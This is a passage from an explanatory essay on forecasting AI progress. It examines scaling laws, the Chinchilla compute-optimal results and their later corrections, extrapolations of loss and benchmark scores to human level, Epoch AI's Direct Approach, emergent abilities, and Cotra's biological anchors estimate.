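Kaplan's formulas cannot hold forever, because they let the loss fall towards zero, and no model could predict text perfectly. Someone who writes "my sister's name is" could continue in thousands of ways, and even a reader who knew everything about English would often guess wrong. The average uncertainty that remains for the best possible predictor is the entropy of the text, and the loss cannot fall below it.

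Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added this floor to the formula by splitting the loss into an irreducible part, which stays constant, and a reducible part, which falls as a power law. The reducible part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The formula fitted images, video and mathematics problems well. On images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters had almost no reducible loss left.

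For language, the field that mattered most to forecasters, the data gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of text, the floor below which loss cannot fall, even with GPT-3's results. GPT-3's compute curve therefore has no floor in it and must give impossibly low values if someone extends it far enough. A forecaster in 2020 could not tell where that would start to happen.

Models can keep becoming more capable even as the loss curve flattens. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. This would raise the loss by a constant amount that no model could remove, so the loss's distance from its floor, the lowest value any model could reach, is more informative than the loss itself. Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify photographs. Classification kept improving smoothly with model size even after the original loss had nearly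 reached its floor. They suggested that the last few bits above the floor contain much of the meaning, as Branwen had argued about text.

### Where the compute and data laws collide

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that two of their laws eventually contradict each other. Developers who followed their advice would use only about 1.8 times as much text for a tenfold increase in compute. That much extra text can lower the loss by at most about 5.5 per cent under the data law, but the compute law predicts a fall of 11 per cent. The two lines must therefore cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them has to fail.

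"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its compute and data trends for loss would cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these values could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. It conjectured that by this point a transformer might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute four months later. If the conjecture had been right, language models would have had little left to learn from text by about 2021.

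Henighan and colleagues offered a less drastic explanation, in which the compute curve bends until it meets the data law. They added that the best balance between model size and data might then change. They still found that model size should grow as roughly the 0.7 power of compute for language, images, video and mathematics, which made the advice to build larger models look universal.

### Chinchilla

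DeepMind overturned that advice in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

- **Lowest point at each budget.** They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best model size grew as the 0.50 power of compute, and so did the best amount of data.
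- **Fixed budgets.** For nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, they varied the model size. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, so the losses formed a valley, and they located its bottom. The exponents were 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data.
- **A single formula.** They fitted all the final losses at once with L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28. The first term is the irreducible loss, the next is the cost of having too few parameters, and the last is the cost of having too little data. This gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.54.

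All three imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should increase roughly 3.2-fold. In practice this means training on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it on a schedule during a run, and the final reductions lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had set every schedule for the same number of tokens and used losses measured partway through to represent shorter runs. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended at that point, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Kaplan's models were also mostly smaller than Hoffmann's, and the trend curves slightly as models grow.

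In their main test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, 70 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had on average expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4 per cent. Chinchilla also used a slightly different training method, so data may not explain the whole gap. Hoffmann and colleagues ran no comparable tests at intermediate scales.

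Growing model size and data equally also nearly removes Kaplan's contradiction. Data then grows as the square root of compute, so under Kaplan's data law the loss can fall by about 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as the compute law's 11 per cent. The two laws crossed mostly because of the advice to add so little data.

### Corrections to the Chinchilla formula

The single formula had mistakes of its own. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded its exponents too much, and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer. Stopping early also explained some implausibly narrow error bars, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected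 formula is L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366.

The correction strengthened the main result. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The corrected formula implies about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 of the runs from another chart by a more precise method and confirmed both the wider error bars and the equal growth of parameters and data. The exact ratio still depends on the training text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work finding that it is lower for better data.

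The corrected formula makes it easy to see what was wrong with Gopher.

| Model | Irreducible loss | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher's developers used compute to add parameters when most of the avoidable loss came from a lack of data. These totals can't be compared with GPT-3's 1.73 because the models used different text and tokenized it differently.

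For forecasters, the change in the floor matters more than the change in the exponents. Raising the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 reduces Chinchilla's apparent room for improvement by almost a third, from 0.23 to 0.16 nats. The higher estimate came from fitting the same kind of formula more carefully, without any new experiments.

### Parameter counts and the supply of text

Before Chinchilla, the number of parameters was a popular measure of progress. It had tripled between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, while the amount of training text had stayed at around 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters, beat both models on most of the tests they shared. Growth in parameters was therefore an unreliable sign of how fast AI was approaching the brain, because developers could add parameters without making the best use of their compute.

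The change also affected forecasts that started from a target model size. Under Kaplan's fit, a trillion parameters is the best size for a compute budget of around 10²⁴ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues put that budget at more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
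| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

A forecaster who counted compute instead could draw a more optimistic conclusion, since the same amount of compute now produced a better model. The 2026 post on algorithmic progress treats this improvement as the correction of a single mistake that hardly mattered until training runs became very large. If so, the gain was a one-off, and forecasters should not expect a similar one every year.

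Text now looked like a possible limit. By Kaplan's rule, a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 2 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 32 trillion, three times what Jones had thought a determined company could collect. The shortage was not immediate, because Chinchilla's training run used only about a fifth of the news articles in DeepMind's collection, although it went through Wikipedia more than three times. Developers can also reuse text, though with diminishing returns. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 extension of the formula that accounts for repeated text by replacing the token count with an "effective" amount of data.

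### Dates, abilities and general intelligence

These formulas relate loss to compute, so predicting when a model will reach a given loss requires a separate assumption about how fast compute will grow. At the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020, a hundredfold increase in compute takes just under three years. If spending stayed flat and compute per dollar doubled every two years, reaching the same compute, and so the same predicted loss, would take more than thirteen years.

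Scaling laws also don't predict which specific abilities a model will have. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it. Brown and colleagues found an example when they tested GPT-3 and smaller models on predicting the last word of a passage. Presenting the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several worked examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent but raised GPT-3's by 10 per cent. The loss curve does not predict this difference.

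Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in ability. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1 per cent lower than Gopher's, yet its accuracy on MMLU was 7.6 percentage points higher. Loss does sometimes track performance closely. In Henighan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on harder problems. But the researchers found this by testing the models on those problems, which a forecaster can't do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

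No point on a scaling curve marks general intelligence. The only special value in the formulas is the lowest possible loss, where a model would predict text as well as anything could, and there is no reason to think that human-level reasoning starts there. To place human ability on the curve, a forecaster must measure how well people predict text and then argue that a model that predicts text equally well would also match people at other work.

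## Can a loss curve be extended to human level and given a date?

In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen tried to estimate when a model would reach human level by extending the loss curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions. Branwen guessed where people would fall on the curve, calculated how much compute a model would need to get there, and arrived at two dates, 2027 and 2038. Branwen introduced the calculation with the words "if we irresponsibly extrapolate", and it is short enough to check line by line.

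### From a loss of 1.73 to 2027 and 2038

On the curve, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, GPT-3 has a loss of 1.73. Branwen assumed that people make about half as much error, which puts them at 0.86. Solving for the compute gives

C = (2.57 ÷ 0.86)^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 8 × 10⁹ petaflop/s-days.

That is 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The first date assumes that compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported. Branwen counted 22 doublings, which take a little over six years, and arrived at 2027. The exact number is just over 21, which gives mid-2026 if the count starts at GPT-3's release. At GPT-3's price per unit of compute, the run would have cost about $11 trillion in 2020 (Branwen rounded this to $10 trillion). If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would still cost about $1.4 trillion in 2026. Branwen said that predictions like this were a good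 reason to expect the trend to break.

The second date is when the cost of the run would fall from $10 trillion to a fixed budget of $1 billion. If the cost halves every 16 months, this takes a little over 13 halvings. Branwen allowed 14, or about 18 years, and arrived at 2038. But Branwen mistakenly treated the 16-month figure as covering both hardware and algorithms, when Hernandez and Brown had measured only algorithms. If the cost falls at the combined rate of about 2.4-fold a year, it reaches $1 billion around the start of 2031.

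### How much depends on the target

Because the exponent is so small, a slight change in the target loss changes the required compute enormously. The table shows both calculations for other guesses about human loss, with years counted from GPT-3's release and Branwen's 16-month halving unchanged.

| Assumed human loss | Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Years if compute doubles every 3.4 months | Years until the run costs $1 billion |
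|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 2,100 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 95,000 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 2.2 million | 6 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 10 million | 7 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 160 million | 8 | 26 |

Lowering the target from 0.86 to 0.80, a change of 7 per cent, multiplies the required compute by about 4.5. That delays the first date by seven months and the second by almost three years. The first date moves less because it assumes such fast growth in compute that nearly any error in the target would have little effect on it. Its stability is therefore not evidence that the target is right.

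The formula also has no term for irreducible loss. If the entropy of web text is above 0.86 nats per token, no amount of compute will reach the target. If it is about 1.7, as Kaplan and colleagues conjectured, GPT-3 had already almost reached it. The same problem arises with Chinchilla, whose loss under the corrected formula is 1.97. Half of that is 0.99, far below the estimated floor of 1.82. People cannot predict below the floor either, so if the target is unreachable, the guess about human loss was wrong, and the compute needed to match people could be far smaller.

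### Where people fall on the curve

Branwen found no measurement of human performance on WebText, the text behind the curve, and estimated the factor of two from other datasets. Most of those results are given as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 20 means the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples in its prompt and 1.92 with several. OpenAI had given human perplexity as 1 to 2 in a blog post, without citing a source. On the One Billion Word benchmark, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43 and people supposedly had 12.

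Branwen did not show how these figures lead to "twice the absolute error". The LAMBADA perplexities differ by roughly that factor, but halving the perplexity does not halve the loss. It lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, from 1.73 to 1.04, which the curve reaches with about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, a fiftieth of Branwen's figure. Lukas Finnveden, who made a rival extrapolation, also thought the calculation odd. As he read it, Branwen had taken the gap between GPT-3 and people on LAMBADA and assumed it would close at the rate at which loss falls on general text, although GPT-3's results on LAMBADA were improving much faster. He also objected that Branwen had ignored the expected change in the scaling law where the compute and data laws cross. He thought about 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough to match people on the benchmarks closest to text prediction if progress on them continued, and about 10³⁰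 if it slowed to the general rate.

The human figures are less reliable than they appear. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the perplexity of 12 to a 2017 study in which people rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human" but did not predict any words. The researchers fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexity of some early language models, then extended it far beyond those models to the rating that human writing received. The LAMBADA figure was probably an educated guess based on how the dataset was made.

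Shlegeris and colleagues then had 60 people guess random web text one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. In another game, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and gave the probability that each was the real one. Their estimated perplexity was worse than that of the smallest GPT-2.

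These experiments probably understate human ability somewhat. Players had to deal with fragments of words, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. The second game also penalised people who are bad at stating probabilities, and some players found its scoring confusing. But these problems would have to be large to erase a gap of 27 percentage points. If the result is even roughly right, GPT-3 had passed human level on this curve before Branwen wrote the footnote, so the curve could not be used to forecast a future date for reaching it.

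### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Branwen wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another fall of about 30 per cent would bring. This comparison mixes units, because 3.3 is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10), while the formula behind 1.73 gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by about 25 per cent. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) read a loss of 2.2 from the results for a model of GPT-2's size in the GPT-3 family, which makes the fall about 21 per cent.

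The error doesn't affect the two dates, since neither uses GPT-2's loss, but correcting it strengthens the broader argument of Branwen's essay. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute should have a loss of about 1.24, which is 28 per cent below GPT-3's. That fall looks smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 when the units are mixed up, but in consistent units it is proportionally at least as large. Anyone impressed by GPT-3 therefore had more reason to expect another big jump.

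### Does predicting text require understanding?

Matching people at prediction would be a milestone for general AI only if it required something like human understanding. Branwen thought it did, and called the argument the pretraining thesis. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, physical facts and other people's motives. Once a model has learned spelling and common phrases, the remaining errors are the hard ones, such as expecting ice cream in a freezer to melt, or losing track of which of a dozen scheming dinner guests knows what. To remove those errors, the model has to learn how the world works. Branwen argued that if a model could predict the next character of every text as well as a person, it could take over any job that consists of writing text, and it would be hard to say what it failed to understand.

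Branwen had never found this argument entirely convincing and compared it to a magic trick that produces intelligence from some information theory and a human benchmark. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that solve AI in theory but need impossibly large computers. A real network might also use its capacity to memorise more facts and phrases without learning to reason, though Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence against this.

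The human experiments show a gap in the thesis, which concerns a model that does as well as people on every text. A loss is an average over all texts, so a model can match the human average by knowing thousands of rare names and turns of phrase while still doing worse than people where reasoning matters. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that writing coherently takes only one reasonable continuation, whereas a low loss requires a probability for every plausible one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise warns that models may owe their advantage to general knowledge and could still be poor at planning.

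Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked the forum question *Where is human level on text prediction*, had worried that predicting internet text as well as a person might require human-level AI. If GPT-3 already predicted text that well, the idea was false, and he would expect AGI later. One reply assumed four characters per token and converted GPT-3's loss to 0.62 bits per character, which is better than the figure of about 0.7 that Branwen's essay uses for people. Another reply maintained that these comparisons mixed different kinds of text and that GPT-3 was still substantially worse than people. The later experiments favour the first answer. They refute the simple version of the thesis, that a model with a human's average loss must have a human's abilities, but leave open the weaker claim that a model whose loss keeps falling will eventually have to learn to reason.

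### Finnveden's extrapolation of benchmark scores

Extrapolating test scores avoids having to know how well people predict text. Finnveden started from the results for GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions and estimated what larger models would score. He plotted scores against the loss, then used one of Kaplan's laws to estimate the compute that each loss would require. Plotting scores against model size would have made the trend look too shallow, because all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more than the small models needed, so they were unusually good for their size.

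He sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible score. For tests with a reported human score, he set the maximum about 5 per cent above it. Most categories improved at similar rates, and he extended their trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90 per cent, and guessed that the S-curves, which level off sooner, would more often be too pessimistic.

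On these curves, near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, costing about $1 billion. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that models would reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Allowing for better algorithms and possible data shortages reduced the cost to $10–100 billion, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware reduced it further to $1–10 billion. Finnveden's compute range is not far from Branwen's figure of 2.2 million times GPT-3's, but it is for a much less capable model. Finnveden expected this model to automate a good deal of customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, though probably not most of the economy. None of the tests measured the upper limits of human ability, and he expected the model to remain a lot worse than people at many important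 tasks.

This was the sounder method, because the scores were real measurements and Finnveden said where the curves might fail. Still, the scores covered only eight models, and the scaling law he used came before Chinchilla. The choice of tests also matters, because designers often build new ones from questions that existing models get wrong, and models sometimes solve a test through statistical quirks that its designers missed. Finnveden later added newer models to his charts, but *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023) included GPT-4's results on only a handful of the original benchmarks.

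### The Direct Approach

In 2021, Barnett extrapolated perplexity to estimates of human level. He explains in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that he had in effect set human level at the entropy of text, which a scaling law reaches only with infinite compute. Human level had to lie slightly above that entropy. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how far above, using a new loss-based method known as the Direct Approach.

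Barnett and Besiroglu's method works like a Turing test. A judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token shifts the odds a little. For an ideal judge, the average shift equals the model's reducible loss, which is the part of its loss above the irreducible minimum. Liu explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens the judge needs. If a model can write a whole scientific paper before an expert can tell that a person didn't write it, Barnett and Besiroglu treat the model as at least as competent as the scientists it imitates.

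The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a length. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.
2. Work out how much evidence the judge needs. Starting from even odds, an ideal judge who stops at 90 per cent confidence needs about 1.76 nats on average.
3. Allow for human weakness. Real judges miss most of the clues, so the method divides the evidence in each token by a "slowdown factor", here 50.
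4. Solve for the loss, then the compute. The reducible loss must fall to 1.76 × 50 ÷ 5,600, or about 0.016 nats per token. Chinchilla's was about 0.23 under the original formula, and closing that gap takes roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Under the original Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute lets a model go undetected for only about 1.4 times as many tokens, so a text ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute. The estimate also depends heavily on the fit. With the corrected formula that Besiroglu helped to publish a year later, the same paper-length target takes about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about a hundredth of the original estimate.

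The two human inputs are guesses, which Barnett and Besiroglu made by averaging their colleagues' estimates. The resulting ranges were about 10 to 289 for the slowdown factor and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the required length, each covering the middle 70 per cent of the probability. They proposed measuring the slowdown by timing people as they tried to spot machine-written text. Barnett's own central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he thought 10⁴⁰ was a reasonable upper bound. He also wrote that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought existing models were probably worse.

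The result is meant as an upper bound, because a machine can be competent without resembling a person, just as a superhuman Go program is easy to tell from a human player. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but asked for its assumptions to be stated more clearly, since it gives only a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute. He doubted that human judges are just slower ideal reasoners, because people also misread which way some evidence points. A model might also write almost perfectly but make occasional mistakes that reveal it as a machine, like an image generator that draws bad hands.

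A more serious problem, raised by a reader of Barnett's post, is that the scaling law treats all text alike. A model trained on more web pages could therefore lower its average loss without getting better at science. Research also involves running experiments, which Barnett treated as part of writing good papers.

Turning the compute requirement into a date requires forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. When Epoch AI released an interactive version in May 2023, its default settings gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. The last version of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives a median of 2029, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it takes until 2084 or later. Between the two versions, Epoch AI raised its estimates of how fast spending was growing and algorithms were improving. It also lowered the compute requirement because the method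 gives an upper bound, so that 10³² FLOP, for example, became 10³⁰. Epoch AI presents these dates as implications of the trends, not as its staff's overall views. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value, but note that such models have had little independent validation and that the field has few resolved forecasts to check them against.

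### Do abilities appear abruptly?

All these methods work better if abilities improve steadily as the loss falls. Most did in Finnveden's charts, but scores for arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed near zero in the smaller models and rose steeply in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

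Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to the way answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70 per cent of the time scores about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent it scores about 11, at 90 per cent about 35, and at 95 per cent about 60. The score seems to jump even though accuracy per token improves steadily. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

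This explains many of the jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it might seem to. People often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A forecaster also has to find the smooth measure in advance and know how it relates to the score that matters. Branwen had raised this problem in a forum argument in late 2021, asking at what loss a model would be able to break into computers. An opponent replied that many practical measures follow the loss closely, including people's ratings of how sensible a chatbot's answers are. Both were right, because the curve is a decent guide to tasks that people already measure but a poor one to abilities that no model has yet shown.

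Later work improved the forecasts for measured tasks. OpenAI's researchers predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. They extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on a range of tests, which supports Finnveden's first step. But on some tests the models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) offers a reason to expect new skills as the reducible loss shrinks, but adds that nobody can work out the reducible part from the text without asking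 people how uncertain the next word is. Forecasters can locate a threshold only once some models have crossed it, so they still have to guess for an ability that no model has.

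## How did the biological anchors report arrive at 2050?

Forecasters could not find the abilities they were looking for on a loss curve, but the human brain already has them. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then estimated when a developer would be able to pay for it. She dated the draft July 2020 and released it that September. The report is more than 200 pages long with its appendices, and its best-known result is a median of 2050 for transformative AI.

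Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil had asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap, and mostly arrived at dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra argued in Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that these forecasts were too early because they left out the computation needed to find the right program to run on that computer. For a neural network, that search is the training, and it takes far more computation than running the finished program. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, roughly a trillionth of what OpenAI used to train it.

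### Affordable is not the same as built

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. To have something specific whose cost she could estimate, she imagined a single trained model that would have this effect once firms were running many copies of it. She then forecast the year when the compute to train such a model would become affordable.

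The model itself could arrive later than that. Developers would also need suitable data, simulated environments to train it in and people to judge its work, and they might spend years preparing a training run they could already pay for. Regulation could delay them too. Transformative AI could also arrive earlier by a cheaper route, for example if many specialised systems together have the same effect. Cotra told Filan that these considerations mattered less than the uncertainty within her forecasting model, where estimates of the required compute span about 22 orders of magnitude.

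Ajeya Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, assuming researchers had two to five years to work out the details. She then estimated how that requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and how much compute the richest developer could buy in each year up to 2100.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

Four of the six anchors start from the number of operations a computer would need to perform each second to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had written a long report on this number, and his central estimate was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

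The main argument for the estimate of the brain's computation is based on synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Each carries a signal about once a second, and Carlsmith estimates that each signal does between 1 and 10 FLOP of work. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so their internal work would dominate the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much as a synapse.

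Many people object that something as impressive as a brain must do more computation than Carlsmith estimated. He looked for where the extra computation might be, consulted experts and found most of the possibilities not very plausible. Cotra accepted his figure but left a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty around it. That seems like the minimum, because although Moravec's extrapolation from the retina had produced about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, close to Carlsmith's figure, the median of the published estimates that Carey used in 2018 was 10¹⁸.

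Cotra then adjusted for the differences between brains and machines. A transformative model would not have to do everything a person does, so it might need only a tenth of the computation a brain uses. But human designs tend to be worse than nature's. A camera is bulkier than an eye, takes more energy to make and has fewer pixels, and a solar panel captures sunlight more efficiently than a leaf but is far more expensive to manufacture. Cotra guessed that the neural networks of 2020 were about a hundred times less efficient than brains. Together, the two adjustments give a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

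The unit is the subjective second, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in a subjective second, however fast the computer runs.

### The medium-horizon anchor worked through

Cotra placed most of her confidence in the three neural-network anchors, which assume that a transformative model will resemble existing networks but be much larger. They share one formula:

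training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points.

A data point here is a stretch of experience long enough to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The length of that stretch, in subjective seconds, is the horizon length. The calculation for the medium-horizon anchor runs as follows:

1. **Speed.** The model runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.
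2. **Parameters.** In typical networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. People read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second, so a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Each parameter would therefore account for anything from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. Cotra used a value of about 30, which gives the model 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 and roughly as many as the brain has synapses.
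3. **Data.** The number of data points is 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴.
4. **Horizon length.** The middle value for this anchor is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.
5. **Total.** 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of this total. She multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single values, which can shift the median, though it may not explain the entire difference. At least one of her printed calculations also contains an error. For a small model that learns video games, the formula for the data uses 10¹¹ parameters, but the stated answer is right only for the 3 billion parameters she assumed in the text. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, a sevenfold change in the requirement moves the date by only three or four years.

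The formula in the third step was based on the scaling evidence available in early 2020. Its exponent of 0.8 lies between the linear growth in data that learning theory suggests and the slower growth that Kaplan and colleagues had measured. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would require about nine times as many data points and add another four years.

### How long is the horizon?

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided the range into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand:

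- **Short:** 1 second to 17 minutes, with a middle value of 32 seconds and a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP.
- **Medium:** 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a middle value of 8.8 hours and a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
- **Long:** about 12 days to 32 years, with a middle value of one year and a median requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP.

A language model learns on a very short horizon, because it gets feedback on its predictions after every token. Cotra thought models trained in roughly this way could already do a good deal of useful work. To automate customer service, for example, a developer could train a model on internet text, train it further on call transcripts and then adjust it using customer ratings. Most of what the model had to learn would be ordinary English, and the right reply usually depends on what the caller has just said, so the horizon would be shorter than a typical call.

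Cotra's case for a long horizon rests on how inefficiently networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a professional player trains for a few years. A model that changed the whole economy would have to learn new jobs or fields of research about as quickly as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could design such an efficient learning method by hand. They would more likely have to train a model until it developed an efficient method of its own, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution did something similar by favouring animals that learned well, but each test of an animal's ability to learn lasted its lifetime of months or years. If testing a machine's ability to learn takes as long, each data point requires a great deal of computation.

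Cotra tested this idea on video games. A person needs a few hours to get good at an unfamiliar game, so she assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. Training it to learn new games as fast as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody would have paid that much for a model that learns video games quickly, so the absence of such a model in 2020 was not evidence that networks couldn't learn to learn.

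Several things can also shorten a horizon. Human judges can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth years before the benefits show. A model can learn short pieces of reasoning and combine them into a long argument. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of addition do. And the long-range part of a task may be quite simple. OpenAI's Dota 2 program had a horizon of about two minutes but beat people at a game that lasts 20 minutes, because its fast and precise fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

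A realistic training run would mix several horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent, and nobody in 2020 knew which was closer to the truth.

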